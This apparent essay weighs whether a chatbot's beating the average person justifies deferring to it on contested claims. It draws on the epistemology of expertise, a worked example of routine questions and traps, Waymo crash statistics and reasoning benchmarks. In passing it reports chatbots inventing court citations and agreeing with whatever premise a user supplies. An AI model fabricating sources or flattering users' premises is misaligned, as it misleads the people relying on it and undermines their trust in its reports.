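# Judging AI reliability against ordinary people instead of experts

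## The claim that AI is more reliable than the average person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. Hundreds of millions of people use them to ask about rashes, tax rules, elections and the news. The models make mistakes, including hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. A common defence of relying on the models anyway is that the average person makes more mistakes, so a model's judgment deserves at least as much trust as that of the people one would otherwise listen to.

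This defence joins an empirical claim about error rates to a piece of advice about whom to believe, and someone could accept the claim while rejecting the advice. The gap between the two matters most for contested claims, meaning claims on which informed or ordinary people openly disagree. Those are the cases where a user most wants an arbiter and is least able to check its work. (An "ordinary person" here is anyone without special training in the question at hand, so a heart surgeon is an ordinary person on the subject of tariffs.)

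### How people make the claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a much-quoted version of this claim in May 2025. At a press briefing during the company's first developer conference in San Francisco, a TechCrunch reporter asked him about hallucinations. According to Madhyamam Online's *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges*, which relays TechCrunch's account, he said that the answer depends on how one measures, but that he suspected "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, gives nearly the same wording and describes the remark as speculation.

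Amodei's original claim was a hedged guess, and its context narrows it further. He was discussing whether hallucinations stand in the way of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match human abilities in all areas, and he thought they did not. He pointed out that politicians and people in the media also make mistakes, and he granted that a model's confidence in its false statements is a problem. Nobody had asked him whether a voter or a patient should trust a chatbot over a neighbour. Shortly before, Anthropic's lawyers had apologised for a wrong citation that Claude had put into a court filing.

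Models have improved a good deal since Anthropic released the Claude 4 models that day. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% in November 2026 for an unreleased Google model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The cut-off relates to Amodei's caveat, because a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure can keep its hallucination rate very low and still leave many questions without a correct answer. To show that the Google model hallucinates less than people do, someone would also have to measure how often people make things up on the same questions.

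Jurgen Appelo, who writes about management and organisation design, makes a blunter, popular form of the argument. He says he trusts AI above most humans because the average human is so stupid. *The Stochastic Parrot vs. the Sophistic Monkey* describes how he wondered late one night how physicists can speak of the Earth's velocity against the cosmic microwave background if all motion is relative. His friends and family couldn't have helped, but Google's Gemini gave him an explanation he found accurate and elegant. He accepts that models are biased and can be spectacularly wrong with great confidence, and he would rather text a cosmologist. Since he can't, he thinks the fair comparison is with "your brother-in-law who once watched a Neil deGrasse Tyson video". He is probably right about settled questions in physics, but his evidence is only his own impression of answers on subjects he needed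 help with.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) makes a more careful case, which concerns experts. He starts with Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Raoult's first study did not assign treatment at random and excluded several patients with poor outcomes from the final analysis. A second study of 80 patients had no control group. Few listeners could have known this, and Raoult answered doubts by citing his status. Page calls this advantage "intellectual market power": an expert can oversell claims that the audience cannot evaluate, much as a firm can overcharge customers who cannot compare products. A chatbot makes such claims easier to evaluate. Page asked ChatGPT 6 a neutral question about hydroxychloroquine and got a clear answer in plain English.

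A weakness of Page's example is its date. By 2026 the scientific debate about hydroxychloroquine had ended, and the first paper had been retracted. A layperson in March 2020 needed a verdict while the evidence was thin and the experts were still arguing, and a good answer six years later does not show how a model would have done then.

Others compare chatbots with social media as a whole. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts and gatekeepers towards the beliefs and biases of the masses. Roper (2026) discusses Williams's essay in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* and asks whether language models, for all their faults, might be better than social media.

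Surveys suggest that many people already trust chatbots, but that trust is not necessarily about reliability. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports a headline figure of 58% who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the same finding as 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests, against 28% for elected officials. On that wording, respondents were judging motives. A person can believe that a chatbot means well, or at least has no political office to protect, without having any view on how often it is right.

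### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Someone who gets 14 of 20 questions right at a pub quiz has an accuracy of 70%. Judging whether that is good requires a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. If shoppers average 12 out of 20 on a nutrition quiz and a chatbot gets 17, the chatbot's accuracy is 85%, compared with a human baseline of 60%.

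Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on fifty different days will see rain on about forty of them. Discrimination is a separate virtue: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Picture a friend who gives directions and says "I'm fairly sure, seven in ten" at every single turn, and who is right seven times in ten. Her calibration is perfect. But her confidence is useless for deciding at which turns to get out the map, because it never varies. A friend who sounds certain on streets she knows and doubtful on the rest is more helpful, even if she gets no more turns right. (The formulas come later, with the experiments that measure confidence.)

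A reasoner's error pattern is which questions it gets wrong and how, not how many. Two waiters might each get five orders in a hundred wrong, but if one brings the wrong side dish and the other forgets about nut allergies, no restaurant would treat them as equally reliable.

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgment because it is theirs, either replacing one's own judgment or giving theirs more weight. A driver whose brakes feel fine but who replaces them because the mechanic says so is deferring to the mechanic. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer, checks its sources and then agrees with what they show is not deferring to the chatbot, and much of what people call "trusting AI" is of this weaker sort. Appelo, for example, says he makes up his own mind after three chatbots have debated a question.

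### Compared with whom?

"The average person" can mean quite different things, and the same model can be more reliable than the average person in one sense and less reliable in another. For example, on a true-or-false quiz about disputed factual claims, a model that gets 85% right would do far better than a typical individual who gets 60%.

If 101 such people vote on each question and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, which is better than the model. The average person's score is easy to confuse in speech with the score of people's pooled answer, but the two can be far apart. Real people share many of their mistakes, so pooling their answers helps less than this, sometimes much less, but the majority answer is still harder to beat than the average person.

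Defenders of the comparison with ordinary people tend not to claim that AI is as reliable as an expert. Appelo concedes that it isn't, calling the machine "the next best thing when the best thing isn't around". Page wants a layperson with a chatbot to be able to question an expert. For that, the model has to spot the holes in a bad study, but it doesn't have to be a better virologist than the expert.

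The particular user is the only one of the four who has to make a decision. A pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction knows more than the average person, so knowing that a model beats the average person hardly helps her decide whether to overrule herself. Another user may know less than average about the subject, or may have a search engine open. The next section covers the theory of whether being better than average can justify deference at all, but that theory can be applied only after the model has been compared with the right party.

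### Three kinds of contested claim

Some contested claims have a factual answer. For example, hydroxychloroquine either helps COVID-19 patients or it doesn't. The answer may take years to find, and many people may deny it, but in principle someone can grade both people and models against it.

Forecasts, such as whether the governing party will lose the next election or a new drug will pass its trial, have no answer key when they are made, so researchers can score them only after the event. Researchers also need many forecasts to tell skill from luck. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been sensible.

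The claim that a model errs less than the average person has no clear meaning for disputes about values, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, and even if they do, there is no answer key that both sides would accept. A model can still lean one way. Page grants that language models can display economically left-wing and culturally liberal tendencies when people ask them political questions. On questions of value, such a lean would not lower the model's score on any test, but it could well affect what the user comes to believe.

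Ordinary arguments mix facts, forecasts and values. "Should schools ban phones?" includes a fact (whether phones lower grades), a forecast (whether a ban would work in this district) and a value (how much freedom to trade for better grades). Appelo's list of human follies has the same mixture. He mocks people who think that foreign governments pay import tariffs, which is a checkable mistake. He also mocks those who blame immigration, instead of incompetence, for all of the nation's misery, which is partly a claim about causes and partly a political verdict. Answering the first kind of question well does not make a model an authority on the second.

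### The case for the comparison and the case against it

Those who defend the comparison say that people should judge a chatbot by what would replace it, which is usually a friend, a pundit or a guess. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, published in One Useful Thing in October 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, asked whether the best AI available at a given moment and place would do a better job than the best human actually able to help. Many people, he notes, have no one to help them. He was writing about GPT-4, and he did not think that the models of the time could handle education, health care or mental health well or safely, but people were already using them for all three. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible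 voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) then compared chatbots with a realistic alternative, searching the web, in trials with 2,858 people. Both raised belief in true political information and lowered belief in misinformation to the same extent. This is reassuring about harm, and those chatbots are now more than a year old. But they showed no advantage over a search engine, which most people with a chatbot also have.

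Critics reply that an average score hides where and how a model fails, which is what a user needs to know. Amodei's own remark points to this problem, since people do not guard against errors that surprise them. Mollick and his co-authors call the uneven boundary of what AI can do the "jagged frontier", meaning that AI is good at some things one would expect it to be bad at, and the reverse. In a 2026 conversation with him, an interviewer for Sana Labs observed that models could win gold at mathematics olympiads well before ChatGPT could reliably count the Rs in "strawberry". Mollick added that the frontier keeps moving, so any list of weak spots goes out of date. We have a lifetime of practice at judging what other people know, and people who are unsure of a subject usually sound unsure, but an invented court citation looks exactly like a real one. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public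 tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had fabricated, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The count does not measure the error rate, since the use of chatbots for legal work may well have grown too. But even professionals with every reason to check miss fabrications, and one court ordered attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions. Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses chatbots to find sources but distrusts them as authorities, because in his experience ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations for it. If he is right, a model's accuracy on neutral test questions will overstate its accuracy for users who ask loaded questions, as most users do about contested claims.

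Both camps measure models against people, whereas *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), published a year before the release of ChatGPT, proposed measuring them against other AI systems. Evans and colleagues observe that social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud keep human lying in check. Lying involves an intention to deceive, and a model's intentions are hard to establish, so they proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", a broader category than lies and an easier one to assess. A falsehood is negligent if other AI systems of the day could have recognised it as likely to be false, regardless of what an ordinary person would have known. This standard is higher than the one people usually apply to each other, and it rises as the technology improves. The paper also distinguishes a system's average truthfulness from its worst-case behaviour.

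By that standard, a chatbot could be more reliable than any layperson and still fall short if a comparable model would have caught the mistake. This seems the right way to judge a developer, who can choose to build something better. A person who is ill at two in the morning can't do that and has to decide whether to believe the chatbot's answer, which depends partly on how good the alternatives are.

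## When being better than average would justify deference

A person who asks a chatbot about her symptoms needs a source that knows more than she does, but because she knows less, she is badly placed to judge it. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Modern philosophers ask how someone who lacks knowledge can identify a source worth believing, and what she should do with her own opinion once she has found one. Nearly all of this work is about human experts, and it discusses the average person less than one might expect.

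### How a novice can recognise an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines experts in a subject as people who hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people do, and who have the skill to work out answers to new questions. He adds a minimum standard, because being more accurate than most people isn't enough. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject and Jones avoids a few of them, Jones is better than average but not an expert. A chatbot can be in the same position. On a true-or-false quiz of popular misconceptions, people might average 35% and a model might score 45%, which is still below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

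A novice can't judge experts by comparing their answers with her own, because she has no opinions she trusts on the subject. Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence she might use: the rival experts' arguments, agreement from additional experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, signs of bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't check their premises. She may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first side knows more. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. This doubt applies even more to language models, which answer quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, including those they get wrong.

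Agreement adds weight only if the people who agree are at least partly independent. Suppose that expert X is three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement should then triple the novice's odds that the claim is true. If a second expert, Y, also endorses it, she should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false)

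For a blind follower who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who repeats X only 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to repeat a falsehood as a truth. Asking three chatbots the same question therefore gives a user less evidence than three independent opinions would, if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

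Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that trains a chatbot also has commercial interests, and a user can ask how those might affect the chatbot's answers about, say, the regulation of AI.

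Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without expertise, because they can later see the answer to a question they couldn't have worked out beforehand. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs again after the repair. Someone who is repeatedly right about things that others can only check later must have some way of knowing that the others lack.

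Test scores are track records of this kind, and they are the main evidence that a model beats the average person. But researchers can score a model only on questions with settled answers, so its score is a good guide to a contested claim only if that claim resembles the questions on the test.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Suppose the novice has found a source that is more reliable than she is. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief should replace the novice's other reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. Zagzebski calls this preemption, an idea she adapts from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. The novice still remembers her own reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering whether she is in a hurry. Zagzebski thinks that even an inanimate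 object such as a satnav can be an authority in this sense, although she holds that trust between persons adds something a satnav can't provide.

For Zagzebski, a source is an authority for someone when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the source believes than by trying to work the matter out herself. This condition compares the source with the person relying on it, not with the average person, so a model that is more reliable than average satisfies it for some users and not for others.

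The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) quotes Raz's version at length before attacking it. If you are wrong more often than some authority over a range of cases, you might make up your own mind first and then give the authority's view some extra weight. Your error rate would fall to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changed your mind, but it would stay as high as before in the cases where you still disagreed. So you would do better to defer every time. Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects guess whether a red or a green light will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about three quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

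Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available. You presumably feel surest in the cases where you still disagree with the authority after giving its view extra weight. If you are no more likely to be right when you feel sure, Raz's conclusion follows. But if you tend to feel sure in just those cases where you know something the authority doesn't, keeping your own view could improve your record.

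Arnon Keren, another philosopher who accepts preemption, objects that Raz's argument overlooks the option of suspending judgment. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but someone considering a claim doesn't have to believe or disbelieve it. Suspending judgment avoids a false belief but gives up the chance of a true one. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the novice will still do best to follow it. That reply works for a chatbot only if it declines to answer when it should.

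Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption. She argues that it would make it rational for a cult member to believe the cult's leader, if the member had conscientiously judged the leader to be the better guide. She also argues that it leaves too little room for noticing when an authority has said something outrageous. Zagzebski answers that an absurd instruction, such as a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, can destroy the patient's belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey points out that the order looks absurd only because of what else the patient knows about pills, and preemption requires the patient to have set that knowledge aside. Preemption also offers no good way to choose between two authorities who disagree.

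Lackey also denies that the track-record argument supports always deferring to an authority. She says that following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful would produce even better results. She would instead treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh alongside everything else one knows. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. An advisor should be able to explain a claim and respond to challenges, and Lackey thinks these qualities help people choose between experts when they can't tell which one is right. This last suggestion is the least convincing part of her view for chatbots. A chatbot will explain a false claim for as long as a user asks it to, so its skill at explaining is poor evidence that it is reliable. Lackey does say that an expert must also be reliable, but a novice would again need a track record to judge that.

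In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip sees some merit in preemption as advice to people with limited abilities. An ideal reasoner could give an expert's opinion a lot of weight and her own just a little. Real people tend to be overconfident and will probably give their own opinion too much weight, so they may do better to set it aside entirely. This is most plausible for someone who isn't competent to assess the evidence at all, such as a layperson reading raw climate data. Lackey's objection about absurd claims is strongest against deference to a single expert. Worsnip thinks it has less force against a broad consensus, since scientific truths can themselves look absurd. A chatbot can report such a consensus, but it is still a single source and may get the consensus wrong.

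### Lange's account of deference to AI

Benjamin Lange (2025) extends this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asking when people should defer to an AI system over human experts. His main examples are systems that read medical scans and systems that trade on financial markets.

Lange first asks whether an AI can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose superior position makes it fit to guide someone's beliefs. He uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as forming true beliefs. A source is an authority for someone if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach the goal because it is in a substantially better position than she is. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify as what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. They already give useful information and advice, make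 fewer errors than human experts in some narrow areas, and can find patterns in data that no person could. Users often can't see how these systems work, but most patients can't follow a human specialist's reasoning either. If someone objects that machines have no beliefs, Lange prefers to drop the requirement that an authority have them.

Lange then defines AI preemptionism as the view that when a recognised artificial authority gives an output on a question in its domain, the user should let that output replace her own reasons for and against. He again relies on Raz's argument that if a system reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgment will lower your accuracy. Lange adds that machines don't get tired, can improve faster than people, and work free of social or economic pressure. The last claim is too generous, because companies under commercial pressure build the systems.

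Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks three standard objections to preemption become more serious with machines:

- No authority is infallible, and an authority may have missed something that the novice knows. A machine with an impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- Preemption can trap people in communities with corrupt standards. AI systems also shape what people see and read, and Lange argues that they show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that would give a failing human authority away.
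- A person who gives up her own reasons needs something to put in their place. A human expert can usually offer a rationale that others can partly reconstruct, but many AI systems return only a verdict. A doctor who adopts such a verdict has lost her own grounds for a diagnosis and gained no new ones.

The claims about hesitation and missing rationales fit an AI that reads scans better than a chatbot. Current chatbots give reasons at length and sometimes voice doubt or decline to answer. Experiments can test whether they voice doubt when they are likely to be wrong. Giving reasons for a false claim can be worse than giving none.

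Lange proposes a total evidence view instead of preemption, on which an AI's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. Under his resulting rule, a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

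This rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user's own view seems to have no effect on what she ends up believing. In practice the rule resembles Lackey's policy of following the authority except when there is a specific reason for doubt, which is not a flaw. Lange also suggests that a user can tell the AI about a fact it overlooked and ask for a new assessment. That is sensible if the system weighs the new fact properly, but a chatbot that agrees too readily may just restate the user's own view.

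Lange claims that his view keeps human experts in practice, so that they don't lose the skills they need to catch errors. He also claims that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, and that it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He concedes that few current systems would easily meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when a reason for doubt arises. Medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and leave clinicians room to question odd results.

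### When the user is an ordinary person

An ordinary person might think Lange's account favors chatbots, because he defines authority relative to the person who relies on it. A model that is worse than every cardiologist could still be an authority on heart disease for someone who knows nothing about hearts. So the comparison with experts, which Lange needs for the professionals in his examples, isn't necessary for everyone.

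The four conditions for withholding deference are difficult to apply because someone has to notice when they hold. A radiologist can see that a scan is unlike those researchers tested the system on, or that the system failed to account for an old fracture, but a patient usually can't. A general chatbot also answers questions on everything from tax to theology, without a clear account of where people have validated it. A user who knows less has more reason to prefer the model's answer to her own guess, but she is also less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

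Ordinary people know some things that a model does not. A patient knows which pills she actually took, and a tenant knows what the landlord promised. In Lange's terms, these are independent reasons that the AI may not have considered, and they give even someone with no training good grounds to hesitate.

The condition about conflicting authorities matters most for contested claims. When qualified experts agree and the dispute is mainly among laypeople, as with the safety of common vaccines, no comparably reliable source contradicts a chatbot that reports the consensus. When the experts are split, the condition applies from the start. Worsnip describes an argument by Michael Huemer that laypeople should suspend judgment in such cases, because if the experts can't settle a question, everyone else probably can't either. If Huemer is right, it hardly matters that the model is better than the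 average person, because the average person shouldn't have an opinion on the question. A voter or a patient may still have to act, and then the more reliable guess is useful, but she can act on it without firmly believing it.

Disputes about values are harder still. Worsnip notes that an epidemiologist's expertise on how a virus spreads does not extend to how much schooling children should lose to slow it. Zagzebski does accept authority on moral questions. Her second test for it, which does not require knowing the right answers, is whether beliefs taken from the authority are more likely to survive one's own conscientious reflection. Lackey objects that the beliefs of an insular group survive reflection very well, because the group has shaped the people reflecting. A similar worry applies to a user who tests a chatbot's moral view mainly by discussing it further with the same chatbot.

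### An example with routine questions and traps

We can test the inference from "it beats the average person" to "I should defer to it" with some invented numbers. Suppose a user faces 100 questions, of which 80 are routine and 20 are traps, questions that tend to fool the AI. A trap might depend on a recent change in local rules or on a word with an unusual meaning. The AI gets 98% of the routine questions right but only 33% of the traps. The user, who is exactly average, gets 67.5% of the routine questions right and 80% of the traps.

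| Policy | Right on 80 routine questions | Right on 20 traps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use one's own answer | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Always defer to the AI | 78.4 | 6.6 | 85 |
| Defer on routine questions only | 78.4 | 16 | 94.4 |

If the user can't tell the two kinds of question apart, Raz's argument applies in full. She can expect to get 85 right by always deferring, 70 by never deferring, and a number in between by deferring on a random subset. For example, if she overrules the AI on 20 questions drawn at random, she can expect 82 right answers. So the inference does support the conclusion that someone with no clue about where the AI fails, and no other source, should prefer its answers to her own, even though she knows it is wrong about most traps.

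If she can recognise every trap, she does best to defer on the routine questions and answer the rest herself, which gets her about 94 right. The nine extra right answers come entirely from knowing when not to defer. She could not have learned this by comparing average scores, because neither her average nor the AI's changes between the two cases.

Real users will be somewhere between these extremes. Each trap on which she overrules the AI gains her 0.47 of a right answer on average (0.80 − 0.33). Each routine question that she mistakes for a trap costs her 0.305 (0.98 − 0.675). Suppose she spots half of the traps and wrongly suspects 8 of the 80 routine questions. Her total rises to about 87, so even rather patchy suspicions are worth acting on. If she wrongly suspects 16 routine questions, her total slips to 84.8, and she would have done slightly better to defer throughout. The break-even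 point is where about two in five of the questions on which she overrules the AI are really traps. (This assumes that she does as well on the questions she picks out as on others of the same kind.)

These figures also show that each side in the philosophical debate is right about some users. Zagzebski's advice is right for users whose doubts are mostly unrelated to the AI's actual errors, while Lackey's policy of following the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful is right for users whose doubts pick out real failures. Philosophy can't settle which kind of user a person is, because that depends on whether the AI's failures look different from its successes. There is evidence that users often misjudge where AI fails.

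Keren's third option, suspending judgment, helps users who can recognise a trap but can't solve it. If each true belief earns one point, each false belief loses one, and suspending judgment scores zero, then blanket deference earns 70 points, from 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. A user who defers on routine questions and suspends judgment on traps earns 76.8. Someone follows this policy when she reads a chatbot's confident claim about a new local by-law and waits to check with the council before believing it.

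Traps are probably more common among contested claims than among everyday questions, though how much more common would have to be measured. With 50 routine questions and 50 traps, the same AI would get 65.5 right and the same user 73.75, so she would do better to ignore it than to defer to it every time. Its score on a test made up mostly of routine questions would not have shown this.

### The user's own accuracy and other sources within reach

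Two further conditions have to hold before average superiority can justify even blanket deference. One is that the user must be no better than the AI. If half of people get 50 answers right and the other half get 90, the average is 70. An AI that gets 85 right beats that average, but anyone in the better half would get five fewer right by deferring to it. The same person can be in the worse half on tax law and the better half on plumbing, so she has to compare herself with the AI on the question at hand, not only in general. Zagzebski's condition already requires this comparison.

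If people are as overconfident as Worsnip fears, many in the worse half will believe they are in the better half and refuse help they need. A user therefore needs some reason for believing this other than a feeling of competence, such as training in the subject, first-hand knowledge of the facts, or a record of having been right about similar things.

The other condition is that no better source is just as easy to reach. If the user in the example could ring a free advice line whose staff would get 95 of the 100 questions right, deferring to the AI would still give her 15 more right answers than her own guesses, but 10 fewer than calling the advice line. Often the better source is a government web page or the leaflet that came with the medicine. It may also be the majority answer of a crowd, if its members' mistakes are independent enough. A user who knows only that the AI is better than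 the average person can't tell whether such a source exists.

The cost and delay of reaching a better source also matter. An advice line may be closed at two in the morning, and a specialist may have a waiting list of months. Ethan Mollick's test, which compares the AI with the best available human, accounts for this better than a comparison with the average person. It would be better still if it included sources that aren't human. For a low-stakes question, searching for a better source may not be worth the trouble. But many contested claims aren't urgent. Someone deciding what to think about the minimum wage usually has weeks to look around, so she should compare the chatbot with whatever she could find in that time.

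### Why the standard of the average driver works better

People accept the average human as a standard in at least one area, driving. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026), Sataua reported on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's estimate as 841 fewer injury crashes.

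An independent study covered roughly 50 million driverless miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure and the company's own both clearly favour Waymo. They measure different things over different distances, so the gap between them is no sign that either is wrong.

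The comparison works well for driving because outcomes can be counted. Crashes leave damage and often a police report or insurance claim, and cars record their mileage. In Goldman's terms, the answer is immediately accessible to novices. Nobody keeps a similar count of false beliefs about trade policy, and the people who hold them may never find out they are wrong.

The average driver is also close to being the real alternative to a driverless car. Someone who orders a taxi doesn't choose the driver, and a pedestrian has no say in who drives past. If a driverless car replaces a human-driven one, the pedestrian faces its risk of hitting her instead of the risk from a fairly typical driver. A regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road is in a similar position, since it has to consider all the trips together. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a contested claim probably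 wouldn't otherwise have accepted a random stranger's opinion.

Finally, a taxi passenger normally has to accept or refuse the whole ride. She can't defer on the easy stretches and take the wheel for the hard ones, so the average risk is the right basis for her decision. A chatbot's user can accept one answer and check the next, so knowing the pattern of errors is much more useful to her.

Even so, average crash rates hide differences between cities and between drivers. The independent study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports its results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their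 phones, so a careful driver who switches to Waymo should expect a smaller benefit than the headline figure suggests.

California's regulators did not treat a good average as a reason to trust a system everywhere either. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles blocked Waymo's cars from freeways because some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. The regulators could withdraw their trust on one kind of road and keep it elsewhere because a car driving in a closed lane is an easy failure to recognise.

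## Reasoning tests scored against members of the public

Most of the evidence that models beat ordinary people comes from tests in which researchers give people and models questions with known answers and compare the scores. The model's score is usually easy to interpret, but the human baseline depends on who took the test and on which of several quite different numbers the designers chose to report.

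### Exams in academic subjects

Models overtook the average person on academic exams years ago. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects ranging from school mathematics to law and medicine. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 34.5% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The largest version of GPT-3, released more than two years before ChatGPT, scored 43.9%.

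By this measure, a model was already more reliable than the average person in 2020, even though it got more than half of the questions wrong. It was like Goldman's Jones, who avoids a few of his neighbours' mistakes but is still not an expert. The low human score isn't surprising, because most people have never studied jurisprudence or college chemistry, and a test of those subjects mainly measures who has studied them.

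GPQA, which followed in 2023, has harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its writers wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web, so they tested the questions on skilled people from other fields, who could search freely. CodeSOTA, a site that collects test results, lists these non-specialists at 34% and specialists at about 65%. In April 2026 it listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9% on a subset of 198 questions. By late October Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* had moved that subset to its list of legacy evaluations, along with a harder successor to MMLU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trend across the field, with models improving faster than the tests meant to measure them.

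On GPQA, highly skilled non-specialists with a search engine did only a little better than guessing. Checking a chatbot's answer may be easier than finding one, but a layperson would probably struggle with both on questions like these.

### SimpleBench

A test that compares reasoning, and not just schooling, needs questions that require no special knowledge. The maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained tried to provide this with SimpleBench, whose questions are about objects in space, the order of events, social situations and misleading wording. In an invented example of this kind, Ana lights five candles in her garden every minute for three minutes, and a downpour begins during the second minute. How many candles are burning an hour later? Multiplying five by three gives 15, but the realistic answer is none.

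An early version of the SimpleBench site said that English-speaking people "can score 90%+" while the best models got less than half of the questions right. The nine people the team tested averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. That was still twice the 41.7% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024.

The gap closed in about two years. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on SimpleBench in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026, which Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter listed as a new record. *SimpleBench* (2026), by the browser company Tabbit, gives the leaderboard for September 8: Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The SimpleBench team claims in its introduction to the test that people outperform every tested model, but the top score it cites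 is Claude Fable's 81.9%.

Whether models have passed the average person on SimpleBench depends on how reliable a sample of nine people is. The test has 204 questions according to Tabbit's summary of its technical report, or 213 according to *SimpleBench* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions with pen and paper, with a suggested three minutes per question.

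Nine people with 25 questions each gives 225 answers. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, the 95% margin of error on the human average is

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 225) ≈ 0.048

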